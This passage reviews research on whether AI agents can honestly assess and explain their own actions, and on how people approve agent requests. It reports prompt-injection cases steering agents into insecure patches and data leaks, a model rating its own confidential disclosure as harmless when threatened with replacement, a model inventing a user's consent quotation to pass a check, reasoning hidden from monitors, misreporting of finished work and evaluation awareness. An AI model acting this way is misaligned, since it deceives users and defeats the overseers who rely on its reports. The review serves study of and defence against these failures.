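Khullar and colleagues compared three formats for asking a model to rate a patch. In the baseline format, fresh context, the user presents the patch in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the user asks for a patch and a rating of it, and the model writes both in one reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears in an assistant turn and the user asks for a rating in the next message.

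The researchers also varied who had actually written the patch. Developers often test a monitor (a model that reviews actions) on a fixed set of examples from other models or from people, because they can reuse the set. Such a test would miss a bias that appears only when a model rates its own output, as an agent does when it checks its work.

The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports with tests that check whether a patch works. The researchers chose reports that a weaker model, LLaMA-70B, had failed to resolve, and asked each model how likely its patch was to be correct. In a second version, they planted fake comments from the project's maintainers in the code, asking for something insecure, such as an unsafe way of running shell commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked it how risky the patch was or whether to approve it.

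Two more tasks involved computer use. One had 200 written scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, and the model rated actions it had not produced. The other simulated a company in which an AI assistant threatened with replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. The researchers also ran simpler tests with essays, short stories and multiple-choice questions.

The paper gives a total of ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, but it lists 11. One of those listed, GPT-4o, is missing from the table that ranks the models. All of them date from 2025 or earlier.

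### Broken patches gained the most

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The rater's AUROC was 0.99 with a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Ten working patches and ten broken ones make 100 pairs of one working and one broken patch. Of these, the rater would rank about one pair in the wrong order with a fresh context, eight in the previous-turn format and 11 in the same-turn format.

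The AUROC fell because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. Adding the same amount to every rating would have left it unchanged. A developer therefore can't undo the bias by subtracting a constant, and a stricter threshold would block more working patches along with the broken ones.

In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted comment. The test used only patches of this kind, so the figure measures how much worse self-review gets at catching an agent that someone has fooled, not how often agents are fooled. Still, users badly need a warning at the approval prompt when their agent has just obeyed a planted instruction.

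The largest shifts came from the simulated company. A Claude model sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

The paper is not consistent about which model produced some of these figures.

| Result | Model it concerns |
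|---|---|
| AUROC of 0.99 falls to 0.92 and 0.89 on the model's own code | GPT-5 according to the figure's caption, Claude Sonnet 4 according to the text |
| AUROC stays at 0.99 in both self-attributing formats on another model's code | Claude Sonnet 4, which according to the caption rated GPT-5's code |
| Approval of insecure patches becomes five times as likely | None named |
| Risk rating of some disclosures falls from 9 or 10 to 0 | "Claude Opus 4", although the model list has only Opus 4.1 |

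If the caption is right, the comparison between ratings of a model's own code and ratings of another model's code also changes the rater, and Claude Sonnet 4 may just be better at judging GPT-5's patches. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 doesn't have this problem, because the same model rates its own code in each format. The researchers also paired many raters with many writers, and the bias was strongest when the rater and the writer were the same model.

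### Stated authorship and extra reasoning

Telling a model who wrote an insecure patch made little difference to how it rated the patch. In a fresh context, the researchers told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention who wrote it. Each model's average ratings under these three conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings changed much more when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier output.

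Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either. The researchers varied how much private reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, and more reasoning weakened the bias only in some cases. They suggest it did so by making the conversation look less like the one in which the model had produced the patch.

The bias is not universal. When models rated essays that the conversation falsely presented as their own, seven of the ten judged them more harmful on average than in the baseline. Gemma 3 27B shifted furthest in that direction, by 2.42 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient. According to the paper's text, however, shifts in the model's own favour were more common in this test.

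Khullar and colleagues describe their tasks and prompts as simple. They did not study long sessions with many actions, and had few cases of a model taking an extremely harmful action without being steered towards it. They also left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, or chose a safer one instead. They think developers can avoid the problem fairly easily by copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating.

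### From ratings to risk explanations

None of these experiments involved an approval prompt, so applying their results to one is an inference. A description that the acting model writes next to a command, such as "Run the test suite", resembles the same-turn format because the model is characterising a command it has just chosen. If the bias carries over, it should mostly lead the model to leave out hazards, since a one-line description has no score to inflate. The bias should be worst for the commands that most need a warning.

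The computer-use tests differ from approval prompts, however, because their self-attributing formats presented the action as something the model had already done, whereas an action awaiting approval is only a proposal. Khullar and colleagues think that producing an action acts as a kind of commitment, which distorts the model's later judgment of it. Proposing an action may create less commitment than having taken it, or just as much.

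The explainer that Anthropic removed from Claude Code in September ran as a separate call, which resembles the fresh context. But it also received some of the acting model's recent prose and had to explain the command in a sentence beginning with "I". The weak effect of stated authorship suggests that the "I" did little harm to the explainer's own judgment. The prose is more worrying, because an explainer that reads "The fix is in, so I'll run the tests to confirm" starts from the acting model's conclusion, while the fresh-context raters saw a patch without the conversation that had led to it. A developer could measure the effect by sending the same commands with and without the recent messages and comparing the resulting risk levels.

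### Tests on newer models

In the closest direct test on a 2026 model, the model found errors in its own work about equally well in the session where it had written the work and in a new session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written the pieces. The same model then looked for the errors, either in the original session or in a new one. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that are reported. F1 was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in the new one, a difference well within chance.

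This doesn't refute Khullar and colleagues' finding. The new session also lacked the original request, which could have hidden a benefit from the fresh start. The errors were planted, while the bias is strongest for a model's own output. There are also doubts about the data. Song discarded one same-session run because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, and describes the remaining same-model records as unverified. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported a clear advantage for new sessions, but it was significant only in the first of three runs.

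Song's data also indicate how much another model's errors differ from the acting model's. Of the errors found by at least one of two reviews, both reviews found 52.2% when the same model wrote them in separate sessions, and 37% to 46% when different models did. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

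*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found opposite effects when Claude and OpenAI's Codex each reviewed their own drafts. It suggests that Claude had already checked more on the first pass, so a second review had little to add. The value of a self-review may therefore depend on how carefully the model checked its action beforehand, which a user at an approval prompt cannot know.

Results conflict on how much models favour text they are told is their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling a text as the judge's own raised ratings from both Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while labelling it as someone else's had little effect on either. By contrast, *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which that model and Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts by less than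 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written them. The smaller Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. Developers are often tempted to use a small model as an explainer because it is cheap and fast, so the Haiku result matters even though the stronger models did well.

Neither labelling test compares an action in a user turn with the same action in an assistant turn, which was the most important comparison in March. It remains unclear whether the newest models still show that effect, and how strongly.

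### Forecasts before the work and reports after it

A risk explanation is a forecast, because the action has not run yet. Much of the research on self-assessment concerns reports on finished work, which the model can inspect. Such a report can be wrong even though the evidence is available, whereas a forecast can be wrong because nobody knows the outcome yet.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of success made before and after an attempt on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which a fix usually involves several files. One agent attempted each task, and another agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the attempt, the second agent had only the task description and read access to the code. Afterwards, it also had the finished patch.

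| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

After the attempt, each model predicted success at least twice as often as it occurred. Forecasts made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than the reports made afterward, even though they were based on less information, but the differences were not significant. In one case, an agent forecast a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was having to know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent put the chance at 82% after reading a plausible patch, but the patch failed.

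The reviewing agent had a fresh context, with the patch in its instructions rather than in its own earlier output. Khullar and colleagues recommend this arrangement, and in their experiment it separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly. Here the same kind of review did little better than guessing, most likely because SWE-bench Pro patches are harder to judge and a fresh context removes only one source of error. Both GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini overestimated success in every comparison, and favouritism towards their own patches doesn't explain this. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than patches from other models, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own.

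Approval prompts usually come in the middle of a task, and the researchers also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, but it fell by similar amounts whether or not the attempt was going to succeed. Growing doubt in an agent's messages may therefore be a poor indicator of how the task is going.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell almost equally for good and bad patches, so it became more cautious but no better at telling good patches from bad ones. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more for bad patches, but the difference was again not significant.

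All of these estimates concern whether a patch would work, not whether an action would do damage. In the earlier `npm test` example, an agent could correctly predict that its edit would pass the tests and still wipe the staging database by running them.

### Do models state their real reasons?

Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they often supply one by adding a cue to a question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the cue changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the cue. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of the field, Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of cue in 2025 to test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer.

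Another approach is to insert mistakes into the chain of thought or reword it. If the answer stays the same after an error is inserted, the written steps probably did not produce the answer. According to the review, Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning was less faithful in larger and more capable models, and that faithfulness varied widely between models. The review also cites an Anthropic study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found cases where the model made up plausible steps to support an answer it had been given. The review concludes that the faithfulness of written reasoning is a highly unstable signal.

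Arcuschin and colleagues' *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models' reasoning can also be unfaithful on ordinary benchmark questions, without a planted cue. One warning sign is a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions, with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

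*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research in which a model's reasoning could seem faithful and still be hard to monitor because it left out key factors. The agent's stated purpose in the `npm test` example could likewise have been faithful but left out key factors.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The strongest recent evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that planted-cue tests are becoming less useful because newer models follow the cues less often, which leaves few cases to examine. They propose instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases.

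In the experiment, a model first answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a similar patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features. A second model predicts the first model's answer for that patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers, and the researchers check both predictions against its answer.

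They call their measure Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 33%. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means the explanations add nothing, and a negative value means they make the predictor less accurate.

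The NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Random variation in the models' answers accounted for less than half of the remaining error in the two models where the researchers measured it. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and models to make the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

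But some explanations made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictor models got the next answer wrong after reading it. About 15% of the smallest model's explanations were highly misleading, as were 6% to 9% of those from the frontier models. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The average NSG was 6% on moral dilemmas of this kind and 43% on a diabetes dataset, so a model's explanations can be much more informative in one area than another.

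The researchers also tested whether a model knows something about its own reasons that other models don't. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The NSG fell in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude models, it fell from 30.2% to 28.0%. The replacement explanations therefore kept roughly nine tenths of the predictive value. This suggests that the acting model's main advantage in explaining its action is access to the task's history, which a program can pass on, and that any privileged view of itself matters much less.

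Mayne and colleagues asked single questions that gave models no incentive to conceal anything, and they say it is unknown how their results relate to settings where a model might hide its reasoning. Their criterion could still apply to agents. In the earlier example of the failing build, the agent claimed to need a clean copy of `tests/` for comparison. If that was its reason, it should leave the folder alone when a clean copy already exists elsewhere. A user can't check this at the prompt, but a developer could replay the task with the extra copy in place.

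### Training models to admit faults

Developers can also train models to report their own misconduct. In OpenAI's confessions research, by Joglekar and colleagues, the model writes a confession after its main answer. Training rewards the confession for honesty and scores the task separately, so admitting a shortcut doesn't lower the task score. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the result as a low false-negative rate, meaning that the confessions seldom omitted misbehaviour that had occurred.

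A related method, self-report fine-tuning, trained models to admit factual mistakes in simple question-and-answer exchanges. According to *Split Personality Training*, the models also became more willing after this training to admit hidden objectives that researchers had given them. The paper's own method puts an honest persona into a small set of additional weights. The program switches these weights off while the model does its ordinary work and on to get a report, so training the persona can't change how the model performs the task. Training with the other two methods could change it, because they train the same weights that the model uses for everything else.

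Khullar and colleagues name confessions as one technique that asks a model about its own earlier output, the setting in which they found the bias. The two findings are compatible because training may teach a model to disclose what it recognises as wrong, while the bias affects what it recognises. An agent that had never opened `reset-db.js` would not know of any problem with `npm test` to disclose.

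Confessions also come later than approval prompts. After an agent deletes a database, a confession can help with recovery or with catching a dishonest agent before its next task. A developer could also ask for an admission at the approval stage, such as which files the agent had not read before proposing the command, but none of this confession research measures how well that would work.

### How often agents misreport their work

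Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives rates of false reporting during training. An automated classifier flagged episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On training tasks shared by several models, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Other recent models fell between 0.16% and 0.30%. The true rates are probably higher, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases.

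On a different test, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest code summaries 4.6% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 65.2% of the time, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog that attributes the figures to Anthropic's June system card. The blog is a weak source for the exact numbers, but a gap between 0.46% and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 suggests that the rate depends mainly on what the model has to report. An agent that has done its work properly has nothing to misreport, and most training episodes are presumably less likely to prompt dishonesty than a test that looks for it.

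Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with each model, in which one AI model probed the tested model's behaviour and another scored it. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models, and less often invented or misrepresented the contents of files and messages. It scored broadly the same as other recent models on leaving out important facts and on not disclosing bad or lazy work. This pattern fits the concern that honesty training reduces false statements more than omissions, although the cause isn't clear from the scores.

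Scores from simulated sessions may also look better than behaviour in real use if models suspect they are being tested. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites results Anthropic obtained with tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic judged that such a suspicion had shaped a concrete choice in 35% of sessions with Mythos 5.1 and 43% with its successor, Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the suspicion made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. Reading a model's reasoning may not resolve this. According to Transformer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

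Anthropic's monitoring of real use inside the company found another kind of misreporting, which directly affected approvals. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit consent, and Fable 5.1 passed the check by inventing a quotation in which the user appeared to agree. In another, a user had typed only "post". Fable 5.1 then told a second agent, in the user's name, that the user had personally written the review it was about to publish. Claude Code's auto mode blocked that command. Anthropic puts behaviour of this type at under 0.01% of monitored outputs. Both messages went to another part of the system, so the user would not have seen either of them in an approval prompt.

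## Experiments on people approving agent actions

A misleading explanation in an approval prompt does harm only if the person reading it goes along with it. Researchers have run few experiments on whether people do. The experiment most like a real approval prompt is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which had 80 people approve or refuse an agent's requests and varied how much the prompt showed them.

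### An allowed step in a forbidden task

In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Partway through, a prompt injection in a vendor's note causes the agent to fill a file called `report.csv` with the individual invoice entries. The agent then asks for permission to email that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the filename is unremarkable. Someone who looks only at the request has no reason to refuse it, but approving it would send the auditor the individual entries, which the user had ruled out.

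Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. In a local violation, the problem is visible in the request itself, such as a recipient the user has banned. The `npm test` example is similar to the invoice case, except that the missing fact was in a script and an environment variable instead of the agent's earlier steps.

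### What the four screens showed

Each participant used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact inputs to the tool. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of every event in time order. The fourth showed the same facts as the third, but organised them around a statement of what the action would cause, with links to the events behind it.

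Each participant judged 12 requests, six harmless and six that broke the user's instruction. The requests came from tasks, some of them 12 steps long, in email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
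| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts with a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With only a short description, people approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. People used the facts slightly faster with the consequence statement than with the log, but they still took about twice as long to decide as with the short description. They also found deciding more tiring. The fourth screen scored 43.0 on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the first.

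The third screen added both a reminder of the user's instructions and a log, so the experiment can't separate the value of one from the value of the other. A reviewer who sees "summary totals only" above a request to send a file may become suspicious without reading any log. The difference matters to developers because a reminder is easy to add. The program already has the user's words, although the explainer that Anthropic removed from Claude Code never received them.

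Every group saw a description with each request, so the experiment also can't show whether a short description is better than none. The paper doesn't say who wrote the short descriptions.

### Why the last step is uncertain

Reviewers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests when shown the log and 29 of 120 when shown the consequence statement. Two reviewers who approved everything would together account for 12 unsafe approvals, so the difference of ten could be due to which screen a couple of careless reviewers happened to get.

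Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that treats one person's decisions as related and accounts for the scenario, the length of the task and the order of the requests. They estimate that the statement lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The statement might therefore prevent about one unsafe approval in every five harmful requests, or it might slightly increase unsafe approvals. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90% chance that the statement helps at all. This result is a reason to try the statement, but weak support for promising users that it works.

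The 31-point gap between the first and last screens is much harder to attribute to a few careless people. But the paper doesn't state that the researchers assigned people to screens at random, and groups of 20 can differ in how careful they are.

Hossain and colleagues also did not preregister the study, and they describe their analyses as exploratory. Preregistration commits researchers to their main comparisons before they see the data, so readers know the comparisons weren't chosen for their results.

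The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities. They lost nothing if they approved a leak, so they may have been more careless than real users. But refusing didn't hold up their work either, so they may also have been more willing to refuse. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

### If harmful requests were rare

Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, far more than in any plausible product. People who see a bad request every minute or so learn to look for the next one. In ordinary use, a bad request may come after hundreds of good ones, when people are already in the habit of approving. The experiment's 12 decisions were too few to produce that habit.

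The even split between harmful and harmless actions also understates the drawbacks of caution. Suppose the rates in the table held in a product where 3% of pending actions are harmful, the lower base rate in the earlier theory examples. Out of 1,000 requests, users with the short description would approve about 17 of the 30 harmful ones and refuse 81 harmless ones. Users with the consequence statement would approve about 7 harmful ones and refuse 137 harmless ones. They would stop about nine more harmful actions, but they would also mistakenly refuse about 57 more harmless ones and, at 17 extra seconds per request, spend nearly five more hours reading.

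Ignoring time, this trade is worthwhile if approving a harmful action does more than about six times as much harm as approving a harmless one does good. The ratio of 19 to one used earlier is well above that. The short description may be the better choice for an agent whose worst mistakes take two minutes to undo. The actual rates would shift with the base rate, probably towards more approvals of both harmful and harmless actions.

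### Where the consequence statement comes from

Four design principles shaped the last screen:

1. Repeat the user's restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the system's own record instead of the agent's paraphrase, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
3. Combine the pending action and its relevant history into one statement of the effect.
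4. Link every claim to the events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

In the invoice example, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the proposed send would transfer the file to the approved auditor. It includes no verdict on whether this is a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the statement with the restriction quoted above it. Hossain and colleagues left the verdict out so that the fourth screen would contain no information that the log lacked.

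The statement comes from a monitor that records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account of it. The 24.2% figure therefore applies to accurate text from a source independent of the acting model, and may not hold for the acting model's own description, such as "Run the test suite".

The statement seemed to help most in the longest tasks, where reviewers approved 13 of 60 harmful requests with it and 20 without it. For violations that depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 with or without it. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files. These groups are small and overlap, so the pattern is only tentative.

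### Testing the monitor without people

A consequence statement can only be as accurate as the monitor it relies on, and Hossain and colleagues tested theirs separately. The monitor tracks which files an agent read before it wrote a new one, and treats the new file as possibly containing anything from them. It then compares the pending action with the user's restrictions and returns a verdict of "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The form in Claude Code's old explainer had no equivalent of "unknown".

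The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions. It caught 86% of cumulative violations with its full record, 64% with part of the record missing, and 60% when it could not trace which file came from which. A product that doesn't log every tool call would therefore lose much of the monitor's benefit.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When it blocked every violation and every unknown, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 43% to 5% for an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 48% to 6% for one built on Qwen3 8B. The share of harmless tasks the agents completed fell by about three percentage points. Both models are small and dated, but the monitor depends on having a complete record of the agent's actions, not on how capable the agent is. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting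 the monitor block the violations it can identify and send the unknowns to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

### People who were not looking for trouble

Participants in that experiment knew that their job was to approve or refuse. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested people who thought they were just getting some work done. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who trained models with access to a forbidden source.) They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and gave each person three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. In every task, an attacker had compromised the agent so that it would act against its user, for example by ranking a candidate unfairly or leaking private information.

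The researchers measured detection in two ways. After the tasks, they asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. The second measure also required participants to describe the attack correctly.

The perception measure is lenient because it counts even vague unease. Every task also contained an attack, so the results can't show how often people would have felt uneasy about an honest agent. The identification measure is stricter than an approval prompt requires, since a user can refuse a bad action without knowing what caused it.

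Among participants whose only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% perceived a problem and 2.7% identified it correctly. Before the tasks, 75.3% of all participants had said they felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. The more confident participants were no more likely to perceive a problem (8.0%) than the less confident ones (8.9%).

The paper presents these percentages as shares of people, but they are probably shares of tasks, because another table lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the group that saw only the notice, which is 101 people in the text and 183 in the tables. Whichever figures are right, most participants completed three tasks with a hostile agent without noticing an attack.

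Knowing that a task was risky didn't help people notice attacks much. Participants rated the attack in a medical task as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. People who trusted the agent less during a task were more likely to notice an attack (23% versus 7%). Li and colleagues treat low trust as a protection, but noticing something odd may just as well have lowered people's trust.

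Nobody in this experiment approved or refused a pending action, so these figures are not unsafe approval rates. However, they do suggest that Hossain and colleagues' reviewers, who were told to judge each request, were more alert than ordinary users would be.

### Warnings that reassured people

Li and colleagues also compared three kinds of warning. One group saw the notice once, at the start. Another saw a small reminder beside every response from the agent. In the third group, a dialog interrupted the user when the agent produced suspicious output and stayed open until the user acknowledged it.

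| Warning | Perceived a problem |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

Correct identification rose from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the interrupting alert. These two figures are described in the text as perception rates, but they fit the paper's results for identification. The alert clearly worked better than the notice, which only 24% of people remembered seeing. But even when the alert appeared at the right moment, three quarters of people perceived nothing wrong.

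Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants took the warning as evidence that the system was well run rather than as a reason to check that particular output. A risk field on every approval prompt could reassure people in the same way, whatever it contains.

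Satisfaction scores would not reveal this. In the group with interrupting alerts, participants who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant on average (4.59) than those who noticed it (3.96). A company that chose its warnings based on user ratings would be relying mostly on people whom the warnings had failed to alert.

How well the alert worked depended on the task. Perception rose from 6.3% to 40% when the agent wrote a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% when it searched the web, but only from 7.9% to 15% for trip planning and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking the agent's work. A reader can see at a glance that a cover letter is bad, while checking an itinerary means looking up prices elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and each figure for the alert seems to come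 from only about 20 people.

If the explanation is right, an alert that interrupts a user to say "this may be risky" loses most of its effect unless it also gives the user something to check. In the `npm test` example, showing the database's address would have been enough.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use an agent's account of its work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web, displays each step with its reasons, and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

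In the first study, people used the agent without modifications. One participant asked for extra items with a pizza order and read in the agent's log that it had added three things to the cart. They believed the log, but the agent had added only two. When the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of 12 answers were wrong. In six of those attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

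The second study tested shorter accounts of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two designs, so these rates are only roughly comparable. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

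Much of the text in an approval prompt encourages users to judge an action by whether it sounds sensible. For example, if an agent explains `git restore tests/` with "I need a clean copy to compare against", a user who judges it that way will approve the command without asking what it deletes.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the agent's full log and compared this display with the ordinary one. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that they rejected two good answers with the old display and none with the new.

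Average confidence did rise among people who missed an error, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The size of this effect is very uncertain because there were only 11 missed errors per display, and the interval runs from almost nothing to very large.

The checklist sometimes contained false statements. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own record and kept the record's mistakes, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly logged as met got a green tick. They suspect that such ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence, but they did not test this by comparing true ticks with false ones.

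In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence statement than with the log. One likely reason is that the statements were correct. A clear summary should make people more confident, which is good for them only if the summary is true.

### The same pattern in code review

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who reviewed a coding agent's finished work. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects and missed the other 43. In 34 of the missed cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

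A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct piece of work came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, it would be a problem for approval prompts, where a harmful action usually follows a run of harmless ones.

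The two experiments had different results on expertise. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Li and colleagues report that, among participants who saw only the notice, technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other users (6.8% against 9.6%). They call this the "Expert's Paradox" but report no significance test for the difference. Programming skill seems to help people find a mistake in code, but it may do little for someone who hasn't thought of questioning the agent.

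People also spent longer on the tasks in these studies than reviewers spent on approval prompts. Those who fixed a hidden defect took an average of 10.8 minutes, and those who missed it took 5.8. Reviewers in the approval experiment typically decided in 16 to 39 seconds. Few people will spend ten minutes on a prompt, so an explanation has to let them check the relevant fact in seconds. Reviewing the finished work instead isn't always an option, because an agent's mistakes can be irreversible, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out.

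### When the agent hands the decision back

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people overseeing a GUI agent, which clicks and types on websites as a person would. The websites contained dark patterns, designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it as disagreement.

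People avoided more of the manipulation when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. The paper reports better results in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. The largest gain was for pre-ticked boxes, which 33% of participants handled correctly when working alone and 80% when supervising.

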